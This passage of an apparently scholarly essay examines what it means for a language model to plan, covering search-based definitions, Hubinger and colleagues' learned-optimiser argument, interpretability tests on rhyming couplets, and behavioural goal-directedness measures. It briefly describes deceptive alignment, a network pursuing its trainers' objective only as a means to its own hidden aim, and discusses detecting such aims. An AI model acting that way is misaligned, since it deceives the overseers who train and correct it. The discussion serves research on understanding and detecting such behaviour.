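*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) kept the planner but changed its output. A universal plan is built from a goal, without a particular initial state, and specifies a reaction to every situation the planner anticipates. For the three blocks, it could be a table with 13 rows, giving the next move for each arrangement. If someone knocks the tower over halfway through, the robot looks up the new arrangement and carries on.

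Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning* that the table must generally grow exponentially with the complexity of the world. Even ten blocks can be arranged in nearly 59 million ways. He argued that an agent in an interesting world can't choose its actions directly from what it observes and has to think before acting.

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that this shows only that an arbitrary set of responses needs an enormous table. The same argument would prove that vision is impossible, since there are exponentially many possible images. Real tasks have structure that a small system can exploit. To show this, he built Blockhead, which copies a stack of labelled blocks. Starting at the bottom of the stack, it finds another block with the same label, clears away whatever is on top of that block, puts the block in place, and moves up to the next. Apart from a simulated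 visual system, Blockhead is a circuit of 152 logic gates, with no model of the world and no search. Chapman showed it solving a problem with 45 blocks and about 10^56 possible configurations.

If Blockhead had a finished tower of A, B and C to copy, it would put C on the table, B on C and A on B. The search found the same three moves, but Blockhead never considers putting B on C first, so it has nothing to reject.

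On Sutton and Barto's definition, an agent plans when it computes a policy from a model, but not when it looks up its next move in a policy that it or someone else computed earlier. This seems right. Someone who works out a route at home and then drives it from memory did the planning at home, and a passenger who memorised the driver's route never planned it. A trained network may be like the passenger, if the good moves were all found during training and the network only stores them.

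Guez and colleagues raise a harder case, a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and they are reluctant to adopt a definition of planning that would exclude it. On the search view, whether this network plans depends on how it imitates the planner. If it succeeds in a vast number of situations it never met in training, Ginsberg's argument makes it unlikely that the network is a plain lookup table. But this success doesn't show that the network searches, because it might have found a compact rule like Blockhead's.

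### Optimisers and bottle caps

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known version of the search view in AI safety. It calls a system an optimiser if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training can optimise a network to classify images without making the network an optimiser.

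Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser, because such a network's objective might differ from the one its trainers intended. Their argument about deceptive alignment, in which a network pursues the trainers' objective only as a means to its own, starts from this possibility. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal workings, so two networks could behave identically even if only one of them is an optimiser.

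The definition is loose enough that it could include a language model that always picks the most probable token, since the model is, in a thin sense, searching the vocabulary for the option with the best score. Hardly anyone would call this planning, because it doesn't involve predicting what any of the tokens would lead to. A search counts as planning only if the candidates are courses of action and their scores depend on the expected results.

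Requiring an explicit objective may also be too strict. A network could compare moves using a score that is spread over many activations and that no researcher would recognise as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Kambhampati's argument from constant time

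Some researchers doubt that a language model could search in the first place. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. They imagine asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms. No procedure can settle every question of this kind, and any procedure takes far longer over some than others. But a model that has to answer yes or no makes the same trip through its layers whether the question is trivial or impossible. (A pass does take longer when the text is longer, but a short question can be very hard.)

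*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) concludes that language models do "approximate retrieval" rather than plan, piecing together answers that resemble their training data. Kambhampati's group tested this by disguising the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocks World problems with ordinary names, but only 26 when the names were disguised.

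No fixed amount of computation can solve every planning problem, but a system with a fixed amount can still search. For example, a chess program that gets exactly one second per move uses that second to search. People's searches are limited too. In one model of human planning that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, a person simulates a few steps ahead and relies on habit to judge whatever comes after.

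A network could do something similar within a single pass. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a network with a small tree search over predicted states built into its computation. Language models don't have this structure built in, and experiments are needed to find out whether any of them has learned something like it. Constant time per token limits how deep such a search could go, but doesn't rule it out.

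A model can also write many tokens before it answers, and each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, describes written reasoning as a way to extend a network's depth. Some problems seem to require written reasoning. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) assumes that each step can pass only a limited amount of information from one part of the text to another, and derives that the minimum number of reasoning tokens for certain hard problems grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

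Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and said in a footnote that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original task. That is a fair defence of a claim about single passes. But a model that needs written reasoning to solve a planning problem can still solve it, just as someone who needs paper for long division can still divide. Written reasoning does affect where researchers should look for the search, because much of it may be in the text rather than the activations.

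More recent results have superseded the evidence for pure retrieval. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without any tools, while the best conventional planner solved 234 within its limits of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. When they replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231 but used many more reasoning tokens.

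Gemini often recognised four of the eight problem types despite the disguise, so memory may have helped with those. But on the four it never recognised, its total fell only from 141 to 134.

These results show that language models can solve hard planning problems, which many researchers had denied, but not that the models search. In Blocks World, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers. That strategy works for any number of blocks and, like Blockhead's, never requires comparing two courses of action.

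### Testing for search

On this view, a network plans if it represents which state follows from taking an action in a given state (a transition model) and uses that model to generate several candidate action sequences, evaluate them and choose one. The three-block problem can show how a researcher might test for each part.

To test for a transition model, the researcher could change the rules so that C can go to the table only from the top of B. The best plan then starts by moving C onto B, which was a wasted move before. A network that predicts the consequences of its moves should be able to adapt without more training, while one that follows Blockhead's rule will try the forbidden move. The researcher would get better evidence by finding where the network represents the result of a move, changing that representation, and checking whether the network chooses as though the move had the new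 result. This test is harder to apply to a couplet, where the immediate result of writing a word is just a longer text. A poet's transition model would have to represent something less obvious, such as which endings would still fit after that word.

A good transition model doesn't guarantee a good search. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put 1,040 questions about planning problems to language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They found that two separate abilities explained the answers better than one did. In their statistical model, the probability of a correct answer is

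p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each a question requires, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other.

The first ability is knowing whether an action is possible and what state it leads to. The second is knowing whether the agent can ever reach a given state and which facts must be true at some point in every solution, such as A being clear in the three-block problem. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly improved the second. The strongest current models may not have this weakness, but a researcher who finds an accurate transition model in a network still has to look for evidence that the network searches.

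The second test is whether the network considers several courses of action. Before it moves, its activations or written reasoning should represent at least one that it doesn't take, such as putting B onto C, along with what would follow. It isn't enough for two possible moves to be active at once, because the same situation may simply trigger two habits.

The third test is whether an evaluation decides between the candidates. If the researcher raises the score of the rejected branch, the network should switch to that branch. If the researcher removes the comparison but leaves the candidates intact, the network should choose badly. The evaluation must also be part of the system being tested. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend combining a language model that proposes plans with an external program that checks them. The combination searches, but the language model alone may only be producing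 guesses.

A fourth test is to give the network more computation, through extra passes or a larger allowance of reasoning tokens. A network that searches should usually solve more problems when it has more computation. The test has to compare the same network with more and less of it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models that used more tokens weren't always more accurate, but this finding compares different models. Gemini's longer reasoning on disguised problems isn't a test of this kind either, because the experimenters didn't set its length.

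This fourth test is weaker than the others because extra time also helps with long multiplication, which needs no search, and may not help a network that always searches to the same depth. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for both gains from extra time and the internal parts of a search in a network that plays Sokoban.

Gains from extra time are more informative if the problems include moves that look good at first but turn out to be mistakes. A network that looks only one move ahead and counts how much of the goal it has achieved will put B on C and get stuck. If extra time leads a network to put C on the table instead, and helps more on problems where the mistake takes more moves to show up, deeper search explains the gains much better than a faster habit does.

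## Planning as a represented future output: interpretability research

A model that settles on "rabbit" at the line break without comparing it with other endings fails the tests for search. Most interpretability researchers would still say it plans if an early representation of "rabbit" leads it to write the word later. Four recent papers have tried to make this idea precise using rhyming couplets, but their criteria differ on what else the early representation has to do.

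Shared notation makes the disagreements easier to see. Let x be the text so far, g the later word (the goal), and c the words the model writes on the way to g. When x ends at the line break, c is "His hunger was like a starving" and g is "rabbit". Let r be a representation in the activations at some layer and position in x. An arrow means that changing the left side changes the right side, so r → g means that changing r changes the later word.

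### Four definitions

Nainani and colleagues give the most detailed procedure. It has two parts, which they call future-token encoding and precursor influence. For future-token encoding, they take a feature's direction d and multiply it by U, the matrix the network uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

scores = U d

The logit lens ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the feature would promote each token if its direction went straight to the output. The feature encodes g if g is near the top of this ranking (in the top ten, in the researchers' examples). To test for precursor influence, the researchers subtract αd from the activations at the feature's position and let the model continue generating. The next token and at least one token between it and g must then change, and g must disappear.

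The test applies to one prediction at a time. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The first three words stayed the same, so by this test the model was not planning for "rabbit" when it wrote "His". It may have been planning when it originally wrote "like", since that word changed to "a".

Nainani and colleagues sort features under four labels. A planning feature passes both parts of the test for a word that isn't in the prompt. An improvisation feature encodes g but affects it only at the position just before g. A feature labelled "neither" encodes no later word, though it may still help in other ways, such as keeping the output grammatical. The label "can't say" applies when g is already in the prompt, since the model may just be copying it, or when the subtraction produces nonsense, since nobody can then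 tell whether it removed a plan. Unclear cases are common, and only 24 of 60 programming tasks could be classified as planning or improvisation.

Hanna and Ameisen also require an effect on the words in between, but they care about what kind of effect it is. Their two conditions are

r → g (forward planning)

r → c, where c licenses g (backward planning)

A context licenses a word if it makes that word fit. For example, "had a recurring" licenses "dream". One model continued a story about a car with "a small, curious fox", but "small, curious" does little to license "fox" because many animals are small and curious. Merely changing the words in between would satisfy Nainani and colleagues, but it doesn't meet this criterion. Hanna and Ameisen admit that licensing is hard to measure.

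Maar and colleagues offer a way to measure whether a line leads towards its rhyme. They delete the first line and the last word of a finished couplet, then have the model fill in the missing word. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", or another word that rhymes with it, more often than expected by chance, then the line was leading towards that rhyme. This estimates the probability of g given c alone. The method could miss some good planning, because a poet may work hard to make a rhyme surprising, and it could also count an unplanned cliché as planning.

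Their terms differ from Hanna and Ameisen's. For Maar and colleagues, forward planning means only that r encodes some property of g, such as its rhyme, and backward planning means that the model uses r in choosing c. Planning succeeds if, in addition, r → g and c makes g more likely, so a model can plan and fail. Hanna and Ameisen wouldn't count a representation of "rabbit" as forward planning if it had no effect on the poem.

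Ma and Rui use only two tests. A representation is planning-compatible if a probe can read g from it, and a site is a causally active planning site if patching it redirects the rhyme. Neither test includes c or sets a numerical threshold for the strength of the result.

| Definition | What it requires | Tool | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues: planning | A feature ranks g among the tokens it promotes most, and subtracting it changes the next token, changes a token after that, and removes g | Logit lens, then steering | Whether c suited g; goals already named in the prompt |
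| Hanna and Ameisen: latent planning | r → g, and r → c where c licenses g | Transcoder features, which the researcher ablates or boosts | How much licensing is enough |
| Maar and colleagues: successful planning | r → g, and the model uses r to choose a c that makes g more likely | Steering, then regenerating the last word | Plans that lead to a surprising word |
| Ma and Rui: planning-compatible representation | g is much easier to read at one position than at others | Probe | Whether the network uses the information |
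| Ma and Rui: causally active planning site | Activations from another poem redirect the output to that poem's rhyme | Activation patching | Whether r affects c |

### Why researchers like this approach

Any of these tests can come out negative, and they often do. For instance, Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, improvises the couplet about the carrot. Anyone with access to a model's activations can repeat the tests, and Maar and colleagues ran theirs on 23 models.

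The idea also applies to any text in which a later word matters, including code and answers to questions. Some earlier studies tested whether a model represents the word a fixed distance ahead, such as four tokens, but a rhyme may be six tokens away in one line and nine in the next. Nainani and colleagues avoid fixing the distance in advance.

Under this approach, a researcher needs only a representation, a later output and evidence that the representation causes the output. This doesn't presuppose a mind. It avoids the questions Bratman's account raises about whether a network is committed to anything, and unlike the search view, it doesn't require rejected alternatives. People who disagree about whether language models have intentions can therefore still agree on the result of an experiment. However, the definitions may include some things that hardly anyone would call planning.

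### Three toy cases

Hanna and Ameisen's first case is a model that always prints the same word, such as "no". A probe could predict its hundredth word perfectly, but the model fails Ma and Rui's weaker standard because that word is equally easy to predict from every position. It also fails their stricter standard because there is no run with a different goal to copy from.

Whether the model meets the other three definitions depends on how it works. If a fixed bias in the last layer produces "no", then no early representation affects the output, and the model fails all three. Suppose instead that the model stores "no" once, at the end of the prompt, and copies it from there on every pass. Subtracting the stored word then changes the next token and the ones after it, so the hundredth token is no longer "no". This model passes Nainani and colleagues' test, provided "no" wasn't in the prompt.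 It arguably passes the other two, because "no no no" makes another "no" very likely.

This is still not planning, because the stored word causes all of the words, but the early ones aren't there for the sake of the later one. Hanna and Ameisen say that backward planning requires working back from the goal, which would exclude this model, but their two arrows don't represent that requirement. In ordinary prose, a representation of the topic "hospital" might likewise cause a model to write "nurse" and later "surgeon", without "nurse" being a step towards "surgeon".

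The model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 might do so by reading the last number and adding two. After "4", it would have worked out only "6". Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes this model because nothing in it represents "12" yet. Intervention results are easier to misread. If a researcher copies in the activations from a point where the count had reached "10", the model writes "12", reads its own "12", and continues with "14" and "16". The edit has changed the later numbers, and the numbers in between lead up to them, so a researcher who looked only at the effects of steering or patching could mistake this for a plan.

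Future-token encoding may not prevent this mistake. It requires the feature to promote "12" in particular, but a feature for even numbers might well have "12" among its top ten tokens. Subtracting that feature could make the model lose count, which would produce all three changes. Nainani and colleagues found features that passed both parts even though only one of their top ten tokens appeared later and the rest seemed unrelated to the task. One remedy is to make the edit but force the model to keep the original "6, 8, 10". A model that was only counting would then return to "12", while one that had stored a new goal should still favour that goal.

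Hanna and Ameisen's third case is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from giving the answer. But it would still write "is", since predicting the verb doesn't require the capital. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning without backward planning, which isn't enough to meet their criteria for planning. Maar and colleagues' definition gives the same result. The case also fails Nainani and colleagues' test, because the next token doesn't change. Their procedure would probably classify it as improvisation, although they describe improvisation as a case where early changes have no effect on g.

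The conclusion is different under Ma and Rui's stricter standard. If a researcher replaces the activations at "Texas" with those at "France" from a similar prompt, and the model answers "Paris", then the position of "Texas" counts as a causally active planning site. Ma and Rui wrote the definition for couplets, but it doesn't exclude this case. Hanna and Ameisen seem to be right about this case, because the model has looked up the answer early but hasn't chosen any step in order to reach it.

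### Does "an accountant" involve planning?

The case is harder when the word in between depends on the answer. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant" but would need "a" before "therapist". They found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and helped produce "an". They call this simple planning, and Maar and colleagues treat the choice of article as backward planning. Nainani and colleagues say their criteria work at any distance, but read literally, their test can't be passed here because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" to change.

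A sceptic could say that "an accountant" is effectively one long word split into several tokens, and that finishing a word one has started isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply with the sentence "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to work out that one dog remains before it can choose "is" over "are". It is much less plausible that the model stores "is 1" as a single unit. This is a good reply, and another of their results supports it. When they forced the wrong article on the models, the best ones still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time, which would be surprising if the noun came attached to its article.

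They also considered whether the "accountant" direction might resemble the direction for "an" and so promote "an" directly. When they boosted the "accountant" features but froze all the others, the effect was much weaker. Much of the influence therefore passes through other features, including some that promote "an".

Another objection, harder to answer, is that the model could be described as forecasting the article rather than choosing it to suit a noun. A model that predicts articles well has to take the likely nouns into account, because the probability that the next word is "an" equals the combined probability of every continuation that starts with "an". The two conditions don't distinguish forecasting from choosing, and perhaps they needn't, since the forecast determines what the model writes. On this view, "planning" is a fair name for it. But looking one word ahead is poor evidence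 that a model can plan a whole line, and Hanna and Ameisen found that even the models that handled articles well did little backward planning in couplets.

### What a feature's top words show

Nainani and colleagues state, as one of their working assumptions, that a feature is "thinking" about a word if it ranks that word highly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and a larger version. In the first half of the layers, a feature's top words tended to match the words that activated it, but boosting the feature hardly made the model more likely to write them.

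For example, the top words of one feature in layer 8 were all versions of "primary". When Arad and colleagues boosted it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". The feature's top words therefore seem to describe what the model has read rather than what it will write, which makes a high ranking weak evidence of a plan. Early features could still hold plans, because the experiment measured only the effect on the next token, and a plan to say something later shouldn't make the model say it at once.

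One of Nainani and colleagues' examples shows how this can go wrong. They asked Gemma-2-2B to write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number, which it computed with the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. They traced a plan for the "2" in that formula back to the word "find", in the network's first layer. But the prompt reads "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the model can't attend to later words, so at "find" it had no information about which function it would have to write. Another task in the same set begins with the same words up to "find" and then asks about tuples, so the activations at "find" must be the same in both. The feature there therefore can't be a plan for this formula.

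Features that do promote a word can mislead in the opposite way, because making a model say a word now is very different from planning to end the line with it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested rhymes in four small open models, using features chosen because they promote a rhyming word. Injecting one at the line break usually made the model say the word immediately. In one setup, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the beach he soon found out."

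Jacopin also injected features at every position in prompts that stopped just before the rhyme. In seven combinations of models and transcoders, the effect always peaked at the last position or the one before it. The effects of random features also tended to peak at the last position, although they were usually far smaller. An injection may therefore work best at a position only because that position has the most direct route to the output, so the location of the peak alone doesn't show where a model keeps a plan.

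### When the intervention breaks something

Nainani and colleagues also assume that subtracting a feature suppresses the concept it stands for, but sometimes it clearly does more. When they subtracted features for an opening bracket at a strength of 100, Gemma stopped writing code and repeated "the". They label such cases "can't say", but a model can also break while still producing sensible text. Their third change is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it only requires a word to disappear, which almost any disturbance can cause.

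An intervention is much less likely to produce a particular new rhyme by accident than to remove the old one. Ma and Rui checked this by replacing the activations at the end of the first line with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The target rhyme almost never appeared, whereas activations from a poem with that rhyme often produced it. A test that requires a specific new output is therefore more convincing than one that requires the old output to disappear.

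Subtracting a feature can also have an effect when the feature is inactive. In all seven of Jacopin's combinations, the features to be suppressed were inactive at the position where the intervention worked best. Because these features are never negative, subtracting 25 from a feature at zero pushes the activations in a direction the feature never produces by itself. Nainani and colleagues also subtract a fixed amount, so they may push even an active feature below zero.

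Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this problem is general. Suppose that a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius R centred on zero, so that (R, 0) and (0, R) are both on its edge. Patching the first number of (R, 0) into (0, R) gives (R, R), which is R√2 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each number is within its normal range. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, and they note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by as much as 15.

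Unnatural activations are harmless if the difference has no effect on the rest of the network, but they are a serious problem if they switch on a normally dormant pathway that produces the output the researcher expected, because the experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism the network doesn't use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers dispute how common this is. Ma and Rui acknowledge a related uncertainty about their own positive result, since the representation at the line break might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it artificially.

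### Goals that aren't words

All four sets of tests look for a particular word or rhyme, though some of the definitions are broader. Hanna and Ameisen allow the goal to be a concept, and Maar and colleagues allow it to be several tokens. But a goal such as checking whether a word is a palindrome doesn't require any particular word in the output. A program can reverse the word and compare the two versions, or compare letters from both ends inwards, and the code will differ between programming languages.

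In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied goals of this kind in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model trained to write code. Each of their 253 prompts asked the model to program two to four small tasks in order. The researchers identified 122 attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, whose combined output seemed to represent the next task. They injected that output into another run of the same model and asked it to describe the task. When the output was taken three tokens before the code for a task began, the description was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

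They also transplanted the output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program. The model then carried out the same operation in C++ in up to 96 per cent of cases, although the tokens were different. Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches. A search for a feature that promotes a particular Python token could easily have missed this representation.

The heads' output passes a version of r → g, if g is an operation rather than a word. It is less clear what backward planning would mean here, because the tokens of a palindrome check together make up the goal rather than lead up to a later output. The prompt also named every task, so the model had to keep track of what to do next but didn't have to choose its own goals. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut the 122 heads off from the task and the code, the model could still do most of the tasks, so a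 test that relied on removing the representation might have missed it.

A hidden aim that shapes a whole conversation would be even harder to find, because no single word would reveal it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from something the model did, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, and tracing its causes back through the network. A researcher would first need to find a direction in the activations that represents that action, perhaps with a probe. Hanna and Ameisen note that few researchers have tried this.

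## Planning as a pattern in behaviour

On the behavioural view, a system plans if treating it as a planner predicts its actions better than simpler descriptions do. Nothing more is required, so a researcher can check for planning without looking inside the system. A system with a hidden aim may never reveal it in words, but its actions over many occasions may make sense only as steps towards that aim.

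The view comes from Dennett's account of how people predict each other and the things around them. Someone predicting a chess computer's next move could calculate the currents in its circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance. She could take the design stance and assume that the computer will do what its designers built it to do. Or she could take the intentional stance, assume that it wants to win, and ask which move is best. The intentional stance is by far the quickest, but it fails when the computer plays badly.

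### Dennett's dots

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, addresses whether goals that someone ascribes to make predictions are real or merely convenient. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than listing every piece of it, even if nobody has found that description. He illustrates this with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If it shows five black squares and a few stray dots, describing the squares and listing the stray dots takes fewer bits. With more stray dots, the list grows until the description saves nothing.

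Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell hundreds of thousands of times, or by working out White's best move. The second method is more likely to be wrong but takes far less work. He concludes that the chess player is a real pattern in the cells, although the rule has nothing to do with chess.

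The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Interpretability researchers ask for something similar when they look for a plan in a network's activations. Dennett doesn't require this, and he accepts the awkward consequence that two people could interpret the same woman differently, each predict her well for years, and still disagree about crucial cases, with no deeper fact to settle who is right. Similarly, one researcher might describe a network as a planner that sometimes makes mistakes, and another as a collection of habits. On Dennett's view, if both descriptions are equally simple and successful, there may be no further fact about whether the network plans.

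The simpler descriptions need to be good ones, or the test is too easy to pass. For example, "the boiler comes on below 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behaviour just as well as "the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees".

Researchers already study human planning largely in this way. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that nobody can observe planning directly, so researchers usually fit competing models to people's choices and compare how well the models predict them. In one task, the best route required accepting a large loss early on to reach bigger gains later. People's choices suggested that they look several steps ahead along more than one branch but drop branches that look unpromising. A model that includes this shortcut can predict people's mistakes as well as their good choices, which makes it much more convincing than a model that predicts only the good ones.

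### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They build a model of how an agent with a given goal would behave, and measure how much better it predicts the system than random guessing does. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision among n actions,

MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

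Here s is the situation, d is the action the system takes, and E is the average over what the system really does. p_β(d | s) is the probability of that action under the model of a goal-seeker, and it is proportional to exp(β × the expected value of d). At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. Because β is chosen to give the best fit, an incompetent agent can still count as having a goal. The model is as random as it can be at each level of success, so it builds in no assumptions about the agent beyond the goal and how well the agent achieves it.

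Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The model matches this when

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8

which gives β = log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guessing it is log ½, or about −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. The same calculation works for other mice.

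| What the mouse does | MEG for the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
| Always turns left, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Always runs away from the cheese | 0.69 |

A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable but scores zero, because assuming it has a goal involving cheese doesn't help to predict its behaviour. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, because both behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental.

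Easy goals provide less evidence. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best way to reach a goal in a small grid, then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for that goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, although the agent still behaved optimally.

The result depends heavily on what the researcher measures. With a flexible enough choice of goals, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score when scored on its own actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. A low score may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong goal.

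A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate lack of skill from lack of goal-directedness by first testing models on subtasks, then checking whether they use those abilities in the full task. If a model can take careful measurements but makes only a few when it needs an accurate estimate, its low score isn't due to a lack of skill.

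None of these scores measures planning, though. MEG compares a goal-seeker with random behaviour, and a mouse that walks towards the smell of cheese does much better than random behaviour. To find out whether the mouse plans, an experimenter needs a case where planning and following the smell produce different actions, such as a corridor where the only route to the cheese first leads away from it.

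### Pellets that made rats ill

Animal psychologists had found cases like this decades earlier. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it. Or earlier rewards may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, in which case the rat needn't represent the food. The two explanations predict the same presses as long as the food stays good.

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated goal-directed action from habit with a method called outcome devaluation. Their rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind free. With the lever out of reach, they then gave some rats an aversion to the earned pellets and others an aversion to the free ones, by making them ill after they ate that kind. When the lever was returned, it no longer delivered food. Rats with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed it less than rats with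 an aversion to the free ones.

Withholding the food in the last stage was essential. If pressing had still produced the pellets, the rats could have learned from this that it now led to something nasty, and even a pure habit would have weakened. The free pellets controlled for the possibility that illness makes rats less active. Both groups had been ill and had lost a food they used to eat there, so the difference between them had to come from which pellet the lever had produced.

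Adams reported in 1982 that more training could remove the effect. After devaluation, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing. An action can therefore begin as the pursuit of a goal and become a habit. William James gave the human example of absent-minded people who go upstairs to dress for dinner and end up in bed.

Passing this test requires very little planning. The rat needs a one-step transition model, which represents what pressing leads to, and the current value of that outcome. A simple model-free learner fails because it stores only how much reward pressing has produced in the past.

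### Breakfast for a scrub-jay

Western scrub-jays hide food and dig it up later. They also hide stones, so the hiding could be pure instinct rather than planning. Where they hide things is more revealing. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and colleagues (2007) tested whether the birds choose places that suit the next day's needs.

In the first experiment, each jay spent three mornings in a compartment where it got breakfast and three in another where it got none. In the evenings it could eat only powdered nuts, which it couldn't hide. Then one evening, without warning, the experimenters provided whole nuts and let the bird hide them in either compartment. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the compartment without breakfast as in the other.

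A jay's current appetite affects how much food it hides but can't explain this result, because the bird was equally hungry whichever compartment it chose. Past rewards for hiding nuts there can't explain it either, because the birds had never been able to do so before. But the birds might have learned to associate one compartment with hunger, and that association alone might have prompted them to hide food in it.

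The second experiment was designed to rule out that explanation. The jays now got breakfast in both compartments, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When they could hide both foods in the evening, they tended to put each food in the compartment where it wasn't served. A general association between a place and hunger doesn't predict this.

A sceptic can still propose a simpler explanation, since a jay with an inborn tendency to spread each type of food around would do the same without representing the next morning. That explanation was tailored to the second experiment and doesn't obviously fit the first, where there was only one kind of nut, though a tendency to keep every place equally stocked might explain both. The experiments do make planning a better explanation than the habits psychologists had usually proposed, and the remaining alternatives are specific enough to test.

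### A language model in a maze

Such tests are easier to run on a language model, because a researcher can change the value of an outcome by editing the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers computed the best moves from each position and counted how often the model chose one.

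All of the model's moves were optimal on open floors. This is weak evidence of planning because the rule "step towards the goal" is also always optimal there. In the densest mazes, where that rule leads into dead ends, 66.6 per cent of moves were optimal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a few familiar layouts.

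Grids with a key were more informative. In one, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch the key first. It succeeded in all 100 attempts, but a habit of picking up keys would also have worked. The next grid was a test for that habit. It had no door, so the key was worthless, much like the rats' pellets after devaluation.

The model ignored the key in 83 per cent of these runs, which would be unlikely if it had a strong habit of going for keys. But 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Describing the model as a planner with a weak attraction to keys therefore predicts its behaviour better than planning or the attraction alone.

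They also examined the activations, because a model that moves badly on the real grid may be choosing well for the grid it represents. A probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on these decoded grids. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one.

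This may explain many of the mistakes, but an imprecise map would also make some random mistakes look reasonable, so the figure needs comparing with the rate for random wrong moves. The probe also had to be fairly flexible. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 75.7 per cent, while a simpler linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent.

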